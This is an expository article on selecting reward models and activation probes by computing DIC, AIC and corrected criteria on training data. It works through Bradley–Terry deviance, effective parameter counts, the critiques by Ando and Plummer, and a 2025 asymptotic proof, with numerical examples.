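# Choosing among reward models and probes with DIC and other scores computed on the training data

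## Preference data, reward models, probes and the deviance information criterion

Statisticians use the deviance information criterion (DIC) to compare models of the same data. DIC adds a penalty for a model's complexity to a measure of how badly the model fits, and statisticians prefer the model with the lowest score. Calculating it requires only the data used to fit the models, so there is no need to hold any out.

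That property is attractive to people who train reward models and probes. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to score responses. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output) to detect a property, such as a harmful request. A team will often fit several candidates to one dataset, varying the layer they read from or the number of features they use, and then has to pick one. Teams usually compare candidates on held-out data, which is kept out of fitting and used only for evaluation, but this data needs labels too. The experiments in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing, so 47% of the labels were not used to fit parameters. A team with 176,000 comparisons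 can spare that share, but a team that buys its labels fifty at a time, as in the experiments of *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), has more reason to want them for training.

DIC is a reasonable guide for choosing among small linear models that are fitted to many more examples than they have parameters and used on data like the training data. Outside those conditions, it can favour candidates that are too complex, and comparing candidates on held-out data is safer. No published study appears to have applied DIC to the reward models of language models, so the advice for those models is inferred from the conditions DIC requires.

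### From preference pairs to deviance

Preference data come in pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks one response as the better. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, describes the resulting records as trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To learn from them, a reward model needs a rule connecting its scores to the annotator's choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of response A. Then

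$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator picks A, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become probable. For one pair the loss is

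$$\log\big(1+e^{\,r(\text{rejected})-r(\text{chosen})}\big),$$

which is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice. Deviance is minus twice the log-likelihood of the data, and lower means a better fit. If the choices are independent once the scores are known, the log-likelihood of the dataset is a sum over pairs, and the deviance is therefore exactly twice the summed loss. Put the other way round, the Bradley–Terry loss is half the deviance. Training code usually reports the average loss per pair, so the conversion is to multiply by twice the number of pairs: an average loss of 0.55 on 400 pairs is a deviance of 440. A model that gave every pair even odds would have an average loss of 0.693 and a deviance of about 555. Anyone who has trained a reward model this way already has the first ingredient of DIC in the training log.

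Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with a linear layer that outputs one number. They can then train the whole network or freeze it and train only the new layer, which is then called a reward head. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* freezes Gemma 2, an open-weight language model from Google. The score is $\theta^{\mathsf T}h(x,a)$, where $h(x,a)$ is the vector of features that the network produces for prompt $x$ and response $a$, and $\theta$ is the vector of weights to learn. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability that response $A$ is preferred to response $B$ is then $\sigma\big(\theta^{\mathsf T}(h_A-h_B)\big)$. This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, without an intercept. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes reward-model training in general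 as logistic regression on reward differences. That description is literally true when the network is frozen, which is convenient because statisticians understand logistic regression well.

Most probes are trained on individually labelled examples, such as requests marked harmful or not harmful, and estimate $P(\text{harmful})=\sigma(w^{\mathsf T}h+b)$ from the activations $h$. A team can also train a probe on pairs by asking annotators which of two requests is more harmful. The formula is then the one for the reward head, with $w$ in place of $\theta$. In both cases each label is binary and has a modelled probability, so the deviance has the same form as for a reward model, and DIC is computed from it in the same way.

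### Posterior, overfitting and optimism

Ordinary training returns one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian analysis returns a probability distribution over weights. The analysis combines a prior, which describes the plausible weights before seeing the data, with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. For all but the simplest models, statisticians represent the posterior by a few thousand draws simulated with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

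Not all Bayesian reward models provide what is needed to compute DIC. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the network outputs an approximate posterior for the preference probability of each pair. The mean of that distribution is the Bradley–Terry probability, and its concentration reflects the amount of evidence. But the network's weights are a single estimate, and a DIC that counts them as parameters would require posterior draws of the weights.

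An overfitted model has fitted noise in its training data, so a simpler candidate predicts new data better. We cannot detect overfitting from the training deviance, because an extra parameter never makes the best achievable fit worse. Efron (1986) explains in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* that the data "have been used twice", to fit the model and then to check it. Efron used the term "optimism" for the gap between a rule's error on new data and its error on its training data. We can hope to estimate only the expected gap, averaged over the datasets we might have observed.

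Efron's opening example uses logistic regression, the same kind of model as a probe. He fitted a model with two parameters to 100 field goal attempts by a professional football player, predicting success from distance. The rule got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, and its estimated optimism was only 0.012. When Efron refitted the rule to a random sample of 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066. In a separate simulation, with 20 observations in each trial and three parameters to estimate, the error rate averaged 0.254 on the training data and 0.342 on new data. Optimism depends on how strongly each label influences its own prediction, and this influence is strong when there are few examples per parameter.

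### AIC and DIC

If optimism has a known expected size, one can simply add it back. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike did this in 1973 for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Akaike's information criterion is

$$\text{AIC} = D(\hat\theta) + 2k,$$

where $D(\hat\theta)$ is the deviance at the best-fitting parameters and $k$ is the number of parameters. The factor of two covers two errors of about equal size. The fitted parameters suit the training data better than the best possible parameters would, by about $k$ units of deviance on average, because they have absorbed some noise. On new data the same noise makes them worse than the best possible parameters, by about another $k$. Efron's general formula for optimism gives the same $2k$ when deviance is the measure of error.

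AIC breaks down when nobody can say what $k$ is. Suppose a reward head has 2,000 weights and a prior that holds most of them close to zero. Those weights are not free to chase noise, and charging 2 units of deviance for each would be far too harsh. Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit*, met the same difficulty in hierarchical models, where parameters can outnumber observations, and proposed to estimate the count from the posterior. Let $\bar D$ be the deviance averaged over the posterior, and $D(\bar\theta)$ the deviance at the posterior mean of the parameters. The effective number of parameters is

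$$p_D = \bar D - D(\bar\theta),$$

and the criterion is

$$\text{DIC} = \bar D + p_D = D(\bar\theta) + 2p_D.$$

The two forms are equal because $\bar D = D(\bar\theta)+p_D$ by definition. The second resembles AIC, with the posterior mean in place of the best-fitting parameters and $p_D$ in place of $k$.

The difference between two deviances, $p_D$, roughly counts parameters because posterior draws scatter around their mean in every direction that the data leave uncertain, and each step away from the mean worsens the fit a little. When the prior is weak and the posterior roughly normal, each parameter raises the average deviance by about 1, so $p_D$ is close to $k$ and DIC is close to AIC. A weight that the prior tightly constrains varies little between draws and adds almost nothing to $p_D$. The effective number of parameters can also be a fraction. *Understanding predictive information criteria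 for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) gives the example of a single unknown mean that the prior requires to be positive. The effective number is about one half when the observed mean is close to zero, because the constraint supplies about half of the information, and rises to about 1 when the observed mean is large and the constraint has little effect.

For some models $p_D$ can be negative, but not for a linear reward head or a linear probe when the plug-in value is the posterior mean of the weights. This is because the log-likelihood of a logistic regression is concave in its weights, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that $p_D$ cannot then be negative.

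### A DIC computed by hand

Take the smallest possible preference model. Annotators compared ten pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response, and preferred the longer one seven times. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, the score advantage of being longer, so the probability that an annotator prefers the longer response is $\sigma(\theta)$. The deviance is

$$D(\theta) = 14\log(1+e^{-\theta}) + 6\log(1+e^{\theta}),$$

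with the first term coming from the seven pairs where the longer response won and the second from the other three. Here are five posterior draws, picked for round numbers but with about the spread that a weak prior would give:

| Draw of θ | σ(θ) | Seven pairs | Three pairs | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.450 | 11.174 | 3.589 | 14.763 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 7.182 | 5.478 | 12.660 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 5.195 | 7.027 | 12.222 |
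| 1.2 | 0.769 | 3.686 | 8.780 | 12.466 |
| 1.8 | 0.858 | 2.142 | 11.718 | 13.860 |

The five deviances sum to 65.971, so $\bar D$ is 13.194. The draws of $\theta$ average 0.8, which is also one of the draws, and the deviance there is 12.222. So $p_D = 13.194 - 12.222 = 0.972$, close to the model's actual parameter count of one. DIC is then $13.194 + 0.972 = 14.166$, or equivalently $12.222 + 2 \times 0.972 = 14.166$. For comparison, AIC is 14.217.

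Only differences in DIC between models of the same data are meaningful. The natural comparison here is a model with no parameters, which ignores length and treats every pair as a coin flip. Its $p_D$ is zero, so its deviance and DIC are both 13.863. The coin-flip model fits worse than the length model, but its DIC is lower by 0.3. Seven out of ten is weak evidence, so the penalty outweighs the gain in fit. With 70 out of 100, the penalty would still be about 2, but the gain in fit would be ten times larger, and the length model's DIC would be lower by about 14. WinBUGS's *DIC*, a page of questions and answers about the criterion in a popular Bayesian program, gives rough thresholds: a difference above 10 might rule out the model with the higher DIC, and a difference of 5 to 10 is substantial. If the difference is below 5 and the models lead to very different conclusions, reporting only the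 model with the lowest DIC could mislead. By these thresholds, a difference of 0.3 is too small to choose between the two models.

DIC also depends on which quantity is averaged to get the plug-in value. The calculation above averaged the scores. Averaging the probabilities in the second column instead gives 0.673, where the deviance is 12.251 and DIC is 14.137. The change is trivial here, but it can be larger. *Some DIC slides* (Spiegelhalter, 2006) computes DIC twice for one success in two trials, with a uniform prior on the success probability $q$. Averaging $q$ itself gave a $p_D$ of 0.56 and a DIC of 2.50. Averaging $q^{20}$ and converting back gave a $p_D$ of −0.39 and a DIC of 1.55, although the model, the posterior for $q$ and the mean deviance of 1.94 were the same. For reward heads and probes, it is sensible to average the weights, because their posterior is most likely to look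 normal, and to do it the same way for every candidate.

### Why DIC spread after 2002

A real calculation follows the same steps as the hand calculation. An MCMC run already produces the draws, so the program records the deviance at each draw, averages those deviances, and evaluates the deviance once more at the average parameter values. Spiegelhalter and colleagues called the quantities "trivial to compute". Their first example compared five models of lip cancer rates in 56 Scottish districts. They ran two chains of 15,000 iterations for each model, and repeated runs changed DIC by no more than 0.5.

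The same example shows the advantage of not having to count parameters. One model gave each district its own unrelated rate, so it had 56 parameters. Its $p_D$ was 52.8 and its DIC was 108.6. Another gave each district two random effects, one of them tied to the neighbouring districts, so it nominally had more than a hundred parameters for 56 observations. Because the effects constrain one another, its $p_D$ was only 31.4. Its DIC was 89.3, the lowest of the five, although the model with unrelated rates fitted the observed counts more closely. A penalty based on the nominal count would have been about twice as large for the model with the lowest DIC as for the model with unrelated rates.

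Spiegelhalter, Best and Carlin wrote the first draft of the DIC paper. Giles (2014), in *The Deviance Information Criterion*, quotes the authors' later account that referees disliked this draft and Spiegelhalter went into "a massive sulk for a year" before van der Linde joined and work resumed. The four presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in March 2002. BUGS, the Bayesian package whose Windows version is WinBUGS, computed DIC automatically, and Gelman and colleagues give this as part of the reason DIC had become the predictive measure of choice in Bayesian applications by 2013. Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *The BUGS project*, counted more than 30,000 registered WinBUGS users and reported that the 2002 paper was the third most cited in the mathematical sciences over the previous ten years.

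Popularity is weak evidence of soundness, as Lunn and colleagues acknowledged. They complained that users copied convenient defaults from one another without asking whether those defaults fitted the problem. They also listed two known faults of DIC, which are that it depends on how the parameters are written and behaves poorly when the posterior is far from normal. Other statisticians, they noted, had suggested that it penalises complexity too little.

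## The case that DIC penalises complexity too little

Van der Linde, who helped develop DIC, was among the statisticians who proposed a heavier penalty. Van der Linde (2005), in *DIC in variable selection*, re-examined the quantity that DIC estimates, related modified versions of the criterion to it, and illustrated them with variable selection on simulated data. Tomohiro Ando published replacements for DIC in 2007 and 2011, and Martyn Plummer published a critique in 2008. Millar (2014), in a set of slides titled *Beyond DIC*, cites all three as arguing that DIC penalises complexity too little, and attributes to them the remedy of adding the effective number of parameters once more.

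These critics identify two different faults. Van der Linde, Ando and Millar object to the kind of prediction error that DIC estimates. Plummer mainly objects that DIC's penalty is an approximation, and a poor one when individual observations largely determine their own fitted values. The two faults need different corrections, and both can affect the same model.

### How the charge spread

Introductions to DIC often state without qualification that it tends to select overfitted models, because the same data are used to fit the posterior and to evaluate it. The claim goes back to Ando. The abstract of Ando (2011), *Predictive Bayesian model selection*, reads "it is known that DIC often selects overfitted models", but doesn't mention who found this or for which models. Millar's slides include the line "DIC is known to overfit". *Bayesian hierarchical models for disease mapping applied to contagious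 pathologies* notes that some studies show DIC can overfit, but uses it anyway, as did every spatiotemporal disease-mapping study it cites. *Model selection in extreme value regression for estimation of changes in return values* (2026), which compares models of extreme desert temperatures, describes Ando's 2007 criterion as a way to reduce DIC's overfitting.

The claim that DIC tends to select overfitted models is usually repeated without an important condition, which is that $p_D$ is not small compared with the sample size. *Toward a robust inference method for the galaxy bispectrum* (2019), a paper on the clustering of galaxies, includes this condition. It makes the claim much narrower, and DIC may still work well for a probe with ten weights and a thousand labelled examples.

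The usual explanation, that DIC uses the data twice, is also incomplete, because AIC does the same and both add a penalty to correct for it. Plummer (2009), in the slides *Penalized Loss functions for Bayesian Model Choice*, begins from the slogan "You cannot use the data twice" and then shows that one can, provided one adds a penalty equal to Efron's optimism. The dispute is therefore over whether DIC's penalty is as large as the optimism, which depends on how the model will make its predictions and on how much each observation influences its own fit.

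### Two ways to predict from a posterior

Suppose a team has 4,000 posterior draws of a fitted reward head's weights. If it averages the draws into one set of weights and predicts with that, the expected deviance on new data is the plug-in loss. The team can also compute the deviance of the new data under each draw and average the results, which gives the posterior-averaged loss. For a linear model, the posterior-averaged loss is always larger, because every draw differs from the average weights and most of the differences make predictions worse.

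On Millar's reading, DIC was always meant to estimate the posterior-averaged loss. The first term of DIC, the mean deviance $\bar D$, is this loss computed on the training data. On that reading, the second term should correct for the optimism of $\bar D$. Zhou (2020), in *Posterior Averaging Information Criterion*, adds a Bayesian reason to care about this loss: a Bayesian analysis produces a distribution over parameters, so we should judge the predictions of the whole distribution rather than those of one point in it.

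We can calculate both losses exactly for a normal linear model. There are $n$ observations, each equal to a true mean plus independent noise with variance 1, and the model has $k$ weights with a flat prior. Deviance is then the sum of squared errors plus a constant that is the same for every model. We assume for now that the model can represent the true means.

At the posterior mean, the deviance is the ordinary residual sum of squares. The noise contributes $n$ units in total, but the fit absorbs one unit for each weight, so on average $n-k$ remain:

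$$E[D(\bar\theta)] = n-k.$$

The posterior draws scatter around $\bar\theta$ with covariance $(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}$, where $X$ is the matrix of features, one row $x_i$ per observation. The scatter adds $\sum_i x_i^{\mathsf T}(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}x_i$ to the average deviance, and this sum equals $k$. So $\bar D = D(\bar\theta)+k$, which makes $p_D$ exactly $k$, and

$$E[\bar D] = n, \qquad E[\text{DIC}] = E[\bar D + p_D] = n+k.$$

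Now take fresh observations at the same inputs. The new noise contributes $n$ units again. The fitted values also carry $k$ units of noise from the training data, and this time those units hurt, because the new noise is unrelated to them. The plug-in loss is therefore $n+k$, which is what DIC estimates. If we predict with posterior draws, their scatter adds a further $k$, just as it did on the training data:

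$$E[\text{posterior-averaged loss}] = n+k+k = n+2k.$$

DIC falls short of this by $k$. The shortfall affects comparisons between candidates because it grows with the number of weights. Each needless weight raises the posterior-averaged loss by 2 but DIC by only 1, which biases the comparison towards the larger model.

Ando's criterion closes the gap. In its simple form it is

$$\bar D + 2p_D = D(\bar\theta) + 3p_D,$$

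and its expectation here is $n+2k$, as required. A flat prior is not essential to the result. With a normal prior $p_D$ is smaller than $k$, but Efron's formula still gives an optimism of $2p_D$ for $\bar D$.

### When the extra penalty changes the choice

Suppose two models are fitted to the same 100 observations, one with 5 weights and one with 10. The larger model can represent the truth, but the smaller one lacks some real signal, and the missing part, squared and summed over the observations, comes to 7. Expected DIC is 112 for the smaller model and 110 for the larger, so it favours the larger. Ando's criterion averages 117 and 120, so it favours the smaller. Each ranking is right for the loss that the criterion estimates. Capturing the missing signal lowers either loss by 7 units, but the five extra weights add 5 units to the plug-in loss, which DIC estimates, and 10 to the posterior-averaged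 loss, which Ando's criterion estimates.

Adding a feature that has no effect still reduces the residual sum of squares by the square of a standard normal variable, which is about 1 on average. DIC goes down if the reduction exceeds 2, which happens 16% of the time, while Ando's criterion goes down only if it exceeds 3, which happens 8% of the time. A team that considered 100 useless features, unrelated to one another, one at a time would therefore admit about 16 using DIC and about 8 using Ando's criterion.

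More data would not lower either figure, since the thresholds do not depend on $n$. In his slides, Plummer lists this among the limitations that DIC inherits from AIC, noting that DIC tends to choose too large a model from a nested set even as the sample grows without limit. Ando's heavier penalty only halves the rate of such mistakes in this example. The harm is often small, however, because with thousands of observations a few useless weights have estimates close to zero and barely affect predictions. These mistakes matter more to someone who wants to know which features have a real effect, for instance whether annotators reward longer answers, than to someone who only wants a good score.

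The strength of the argument about the two losses depends on how the model is deployed. A team that scores responses with one fixed set of weights incurs the plug-in loss, and the extra penalty would make it drop features that improve predictions. The argument applies when the system scores each response with a fresh draw from the posterior, as some methods for exploring uncertain options do. WAIC averages the draws' probabilities before scoring them, which gives a third loss. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* states explicitly that DIC estimates the deviance of predictions from the posterior mean and ignores uncertainty about the parameters. Millar's claim that DIC is biased downwards is correct for the posterior-averaged loss, but it is not evidence that DIC picks the wrong model for plug-in predictions.

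### Ando's full criterion and its simple form

The simple form is a simplification of the Bayesian predictive information criterion (BPIC), which Ando (2007) introduced in *Bayesian predictive information criterion for the evaluation of hierarchical Bayesian and empirical Bayes models*. Ando wanted a criterion that would remain valid when none of the candidate models contains the truth. As Zhou writes it out, and on the deviance scale,

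$$\text{BPIC} = -2\log\{\pi(\hat\theta)L(\hat\theta)\} + 2E[\log\pi(\theta)] + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I) + k.$$

Here $\pi$ is the prior, $L$ the likelihood and $\hat\theta$ the posterior mode, and the expectation is over the posterior. The matrix $J$ measures how sharply the log posterior curves at its peak, per observation, and $I$ measures how much its slope varies between observations. When the model is right and there is plenty of data, $J$ and $I$ are nearly equal, so the trace is close to $k$. If the prior is also nearly flat where the posterior has its mass, the two prior terms cancel. This leaves $D(\hat\theta)+3k$, which agrees with the linear calculation.

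When the model is wrong, $J$ and $I$ can differ and the trace can be well above or below $k$. Only the full criterion allows for this, so *Model selection in extreme value regression* describes the simple form as appropriate when the likelihood dominates the prior and the candidates are well specified. The second condition matters for preference data because the Bradley–Terry rule treats all annotators as sharing one set of scores. If annotators disagree about what makes a response good, every candidate is somewhat misspecified.

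The evidence that the correction works comes largely from simulations and numerical examples. In *Bayesian Model Averaging and Bayesian Predictive Information Criterion for Model Selection*, Ando found that the log-likelihood averaged over the posterior overestimated its expected value on new data, and that BPIC's estimate of the excess was close to the true figure. Zhou agrees about the direction of the bias but objects that BPIC is undefined for an improper prior (one that does not integrate to 1, such as the flat prior used above), because $\log\pi$ then has no definite value. Ando's 2011 criterion is robust to improper priors. Zhou also objects that BPIC's formula uses the fit at a single point, the posterior mode, which makes it a less efficient estimate when the posterior is lopsided.

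Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, recommend the simple form to astronomers who compare models of planetary atmospheres. They also give a version of DIC with van der Linde's increased penalty, $D(\bar\theta)+3p_D$, and treat it as a separate criterion. The two are equal under the original definition of $p_D$, as the equation for Ando's simple form shows. They differ only if one estimates $p_D$ in some other way, for example by using the actual number of parameters, which Ando permits under further assumptions.

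In their main example, the extra penalty would not change which model is chosen. They fitted the spectrum of the planet WASP-39 b with and without sulphur dioxide, which takes three parameters to describe. Including the gas reduced the misfit from 236.94 to 216.85, a gain of 20.09. With AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter, the model with sulphur dioxide leads by 14.09. With a penalty of 3, it would still lead by about 11. DIC and Ando's criterion disagree only when the gain is between 2 and 3 per added parameter, so the models they rank differently have close scores anyway.

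A larger penalty is not always a better one. Some software, including the R2WinBUGS package, replaces $p_D$ with half the posterior variance of the deviance ($p_V$). Thorngren and colleagues offer $p_V$ as an option because it can never be negative. Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, shows that $p_V$ also responds to conflict between the prior and the data, which is unrelated to overfitting. Plummer fitted a logistic regression to the outcomes of 235 heart transplants at ten centres, then moved the prior mean of the intercept step by step away from the value the data supported. The variance-based penalty rose from 20.3 to 27.0, while a penalty that measures leverage directly fell from 10.6 to 9.7. A team that compares reward heads under informative priors could therefore get quite different DIC values from two programs, and the program with the larger penalty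 would not be the more accurate one.

### Leverage and Plummer's correction

An observation's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much its own value affects its fitted value. If the leverage is 0.05, raising the observation by 1 raises its fitted value by 0.05. If it is 0.9, the model more or less reproduces whatever value was observed. In the normal linear model the leverages sum to $p_D$. Spiegelhalter and colleagues pointed this out in the original paper and suggested treating each observation's contribution to $p_D$ as its leverage. DIC therefore adds a penalty of $h_i$, the leverage of observation $i$, for each observation to the mean deviance.

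Plummer's approach is to ask what charge would make the training-data loss agree, on average, with leave-one-out cross-validation. Fit the linear model to all observations except number $i$, predict the one left out, and call the error $e_i$. If the model is right, the expected square of $e_i$ is

$$1 + \frac{h_i}{1-h_i} = \frac{1}{1-h_i},$$

where the 1 is the noise in the new observation and $h_i/(1-h_i)$ is the uncertainty of a prediction made without it. Next put the observation back and refit. The fit moves towards it, and the error shrinks from $e_i$ to $(1-h_i)e_i$. The expected square of this smaller error is $(1-h_i)^2/(1-h_i) = 1-h_i$. The optimism for observation $i$ is the difference:

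$$\frac{1}{1-h_i} - (1-h_i) = h_i + \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Add the optimism of every observation to the deviance at the posterior mean. The $h_i$ terms sum to $p_D$ and turn $D(\bar\theta)$ into $\bar D$, which leaves

$$\bar D + \sum_i \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \text{DIC} = \bar D + \sum_i h_i.$$

The two penalties are nearly equal when every leverage is small. For an observation with a leverage of 0.05, DIC's penalty is 0.05 and the correct penalty is 0.053. At a leverage of 0.5, DIC's penalty is 0.5 instead of 1, and at 0.9 it is 0.9 instead of 9. DIC's penalty for a single observation cannot exceed 1, but the correct penalty is 99 at a leverage of 0.99 and has no upper limit.

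The same steps applied to the posterior-averaged loss give a penalty twice as large, $2\sum_i h_i/(1-h_i)$, which is the same factor of two as in van der Linde and Ando. The formulas are approximate outside the normal linear model, but according to Plummer they are correct in large samples for generalised linear mixed models with the canonical link. These models include logistic regression, and therefore reward heads and linear probes.

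Plummer (2008), in *Penalized loss functions for Bayesian model comparison*, concludes that DIC is a valid approximation to a cross-validated loss only when $p_D$ is much smaller than the number of independent observations. The slides call this condition necessary, but it is not sufficient, because a few observations can have high leverage even in a model with very few parameters. In an example from Plummer's 2025 paper, a model predicts the meat yield of 2,835 abalone from their sex, weight and three dimensions. The average leverage must therefore be tiny, but two animals had unusually high leverage. One had a recorded height of 226 and a length of 91, almost certainly a data error, and it accounted for nearly half of the total influence on the posterior. In a preference model with length as a feature, the equivalent might be a pair in which one response is a hundred times longer than the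 other.

### A reversal with 100 observations

The leverage error can change which model DIC selects. Suppose there are 100 observations and two candidate models, each with equal leverages across the observations. Model A has 5 weights, so each leverage is 0.05. It misses some of the true signal, and its squared misfit, summed over the observations, is 70. Model B has 50 weights, so each leverage is 0.5, and it has no misfit.

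The expected residual sum of squares for A is 165, of which 95 comes from noise and 70 from misfit. Adding $2\times5$ gives an expected DIC of 175. For B the expected residual sum of squares is 50, and adding $2\times50$ gives 150. B's expected DIC is therefore lower by 25, which is enough to rule A out under the thresholds in the WinBUGS guidance.

For leave-one-out cross-validation, divide each residual by $1-h$ before squaring. The expected deviance of A is $165/0.95^2$, about 183, and that of B is $50/0.5^2=200$. On this measure A predicts better. The other criteria can be worked out in the same way:

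| Expected value | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIC | 175 | 150 | B |
| Ando's simple criterion | 180 | 200 | A |
| DIC with Plummer's penalty | 175 | 200 | A |
| Leave-one-out deviance, plug-in | 183 | 200 | A |
| Leave-one-out deviance, posterior-averaged | 188 | 300 | A |

Plummer's penalty is exactly right for B. It is 8 units too low for A, because its derivation assumes a correct model, which A is not. The resulting ranking of A and B is still correct.

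Ando's criterion also ranks A ahead, though partly by luck. It puts the gap at 20, while the posterior-averaged leave-one-out deviances differ by 112. If A's misfit were 95 instead of 70, Ando's criterion would favour B, at 200 against 205, while the posterior-averaged leave-one-out deviance would still favour A, at 216 against 300. Doubling $p_D$ corrects for the choice of loss but not for leverage. The paper on galaxy clustering conflates the two problems. It warns that DIC overfits when $p_D$ is large relative to the sample, which is a leverage problem, but recommends $\bar D+2p_D$, which corrects for the choice of loss.

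DIC would be right in this example if the new data were fresh labels for the same 100 inputs. The plug-in losses would then be 175 for A and 150 for B, as DIC estimates, and B would be the better choice. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead tests each model on an input left out of its training data, where the uncertainty in B's 50 weights harms its predictions more. A reward model almost always has to score new responses to new prompts, and a probe has to classify new requests, so the leave-one-out figures are the closer guide for both. The critics' case is therefore stronger for reward heads and probes than for a designed experiment in which the same conditions recur.

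### The Scottish lip cancer data

Plummer applied the correction to lip cancer counts from 56 Scottish areas, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues had used when they introduced DIC. The pooled model gives all areas the same relative rate. The exchangeable model gives each area its own random effect, regardless of geography. The spatial model ties each area's effect to those of its neighbours. The last model includes both exchangeable and spatial effects.

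| Area effects in the model | DIC's penalty ($p_D$) | Plummer's penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Spatial only | 31.0 | 163.9 | 5.3 |
| Both kinds | 31.6 | 166.4 | 5.3 |
| Exchangeable only | 43.5 | 570.5 | 13.1 |

DIC's penalty is almost right for the pooled model and far too small for the other three. Doubling $p_D$ to 87 would do little to correct the penalty for the exchangeable model.

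The average leverage in the exchangeable model is 43.5/56, or 0.78. If every area had that leverage, Plummer's formula would give a penalty of 195. The actual penalty is nearly three times as large because the leverages are uneven and the penalty climbs steeply as leverage approaches 1. An area with many expected cases practically determines its own rate, so its leverage is close to 1, and a single area with a leverage of 0.98 adds 49 to the penalty. The average leverage, $p_D/n$, is therefore only a rough warning sign, and the largest leverages are worth checking too.

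DIC's penalty was badly wrong here, but these figures don't establish that it led to the wrong choice. The lowest DIC in the original analysis was 89.3, for a model with spatial effects. Its mean deviance was therefore about 58, and with Plummer's penalty its score rises to between 220 and 225. The exchangeable model's score is at least 570 from the penalty alone, because deviance in this example is measured from a perfect fit and cannot be negative. The correction makes the exchangeable model look far worse, but DIC had already ranked it behind the spatial model.

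It is also debatable whether 570.5 is the right figure for a disease map. In cross-validation, each model predicts the count for an area whose own count has been left out. The exchangeable model can base that prediction only on the overall distribution of rates, while the spatial models can use data from neighbouring areas. Someone drawing a map has counts for all 56 areas and wants to smooth them, so poor predictions for an area without data may matter little.

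Plummer recommends the corrected DIC for generalised linear mixed models in general, and notes that it takes no more computation than ordinary DIC. The correction is most needed for models with a random effect for each observation. A reward model that gives every annotator a separate set of weights is similar to these if most annotators label only a few pairs. Each label then strongly affects the weights used to predict it, and DIC will penalise the extra flexibility too little even when the dataset is large.

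## The case that DIC is a sound estimate of prediction error

For most of its history, DIC had no proof behind it. In 2002 Spiegelhalter and colleagues called their justification for it "somewhat heuristic". According to *Deviance Information Criterion for Bayesian model selection* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), they acknowledged in a 2014 review that the justification was still not rigorous.

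The weak point of the 2002 argument was that it tested each candidate model on imaginary new data drawn from that same model. The test data therefore differed between candidates, and the one with the lowest expected loss was not necessarily the best predictor. Li and colleagues drew the new data from whatever process produced the training data. They defined error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Twice this divergence differs from the plug-in loss only by a constant that is the same for every candidate.

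DIC has been proved to be an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the plug-in loss, meaning that the average gap between the two shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. This holds for the total deviance, not just the deviance per observation, which matters because differences of a few units in the total decide many comparisons.

### The steps of the proof

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter value that would predict best if the data were unlimited. Nobody fits $\theta^*$ to the data, so its expected deviance is the same on training data and new data. The plug-in loss therefore splits into three parts:

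$$E[D(\bar\theta)] \;+\; \underbrace{E[D(\theta^*)]-E[D(\bar\theta)]}_{\text{gain from fitting noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{plug-in loss}-E[D(\theta^*)]}_{\text{cost of that noise on new data}}$$

We can read the first part from the training log, but we have to derive the size of the other two. The deviance is roughly quadratic near its minimum. On the training data, moving from the fitted parameters to $\theta^*$ raises the deviance by the squared distance between them, weighted by the curvature. On new data, moving from $\theta^*$ to the fitted parameters raises the expected deviance by the same weighted squared distance. The two increases are therefore equal on average.

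The gain on the training data and the loss on new data both have size $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I)$, where $J$ is the curvature per observation and $I$ is the variance of the slope, as in Ando's full criterion. If the candidate is close to the truth, $J$ and $I$ agree and the trace equals $k$, the number of parameters. Since $p_D$ also tends to $k$, adding $2p_D$ to the training deviance accounts for both.

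Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the same argument for AIC in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* and point out a gap in the textbook versions. Textbooks drop the leftover terms of the approximation because these almost certainly become tiny, but a small chance of an enormous error can still make the average error large. In logistic regression, for example, there is always some chance that a set of weights separates the labels perfectly, and maximum likelihood then pushes the weights towards infinity. The 2025 proof excludes such cases by confining the parameters to a bounded region.

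One application in the 2025 paper closely resembles a small probe. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with eight parameters and a weak prior to predict which of 753 women were in the labour force. The effective number of parameters was 8.03, so DIC's penalty was almost the same as AIC's. Li and colleagues did not score any of their models on new data, so the support for DIC comes from the proof, not the applications.

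The proof still works if one replaces the posterior mean with the maximum-likelihood estimate and $p_D$ with $k$, which turns DIC into AIC. So where the theorem applies, a team can compute AIC and skip the MCMC run. DIC is worth the extra computation when the prior is strong enough to matter, but the theorem provides little justification for DIC in that case because the proof assumes that the data outweigh the prior.

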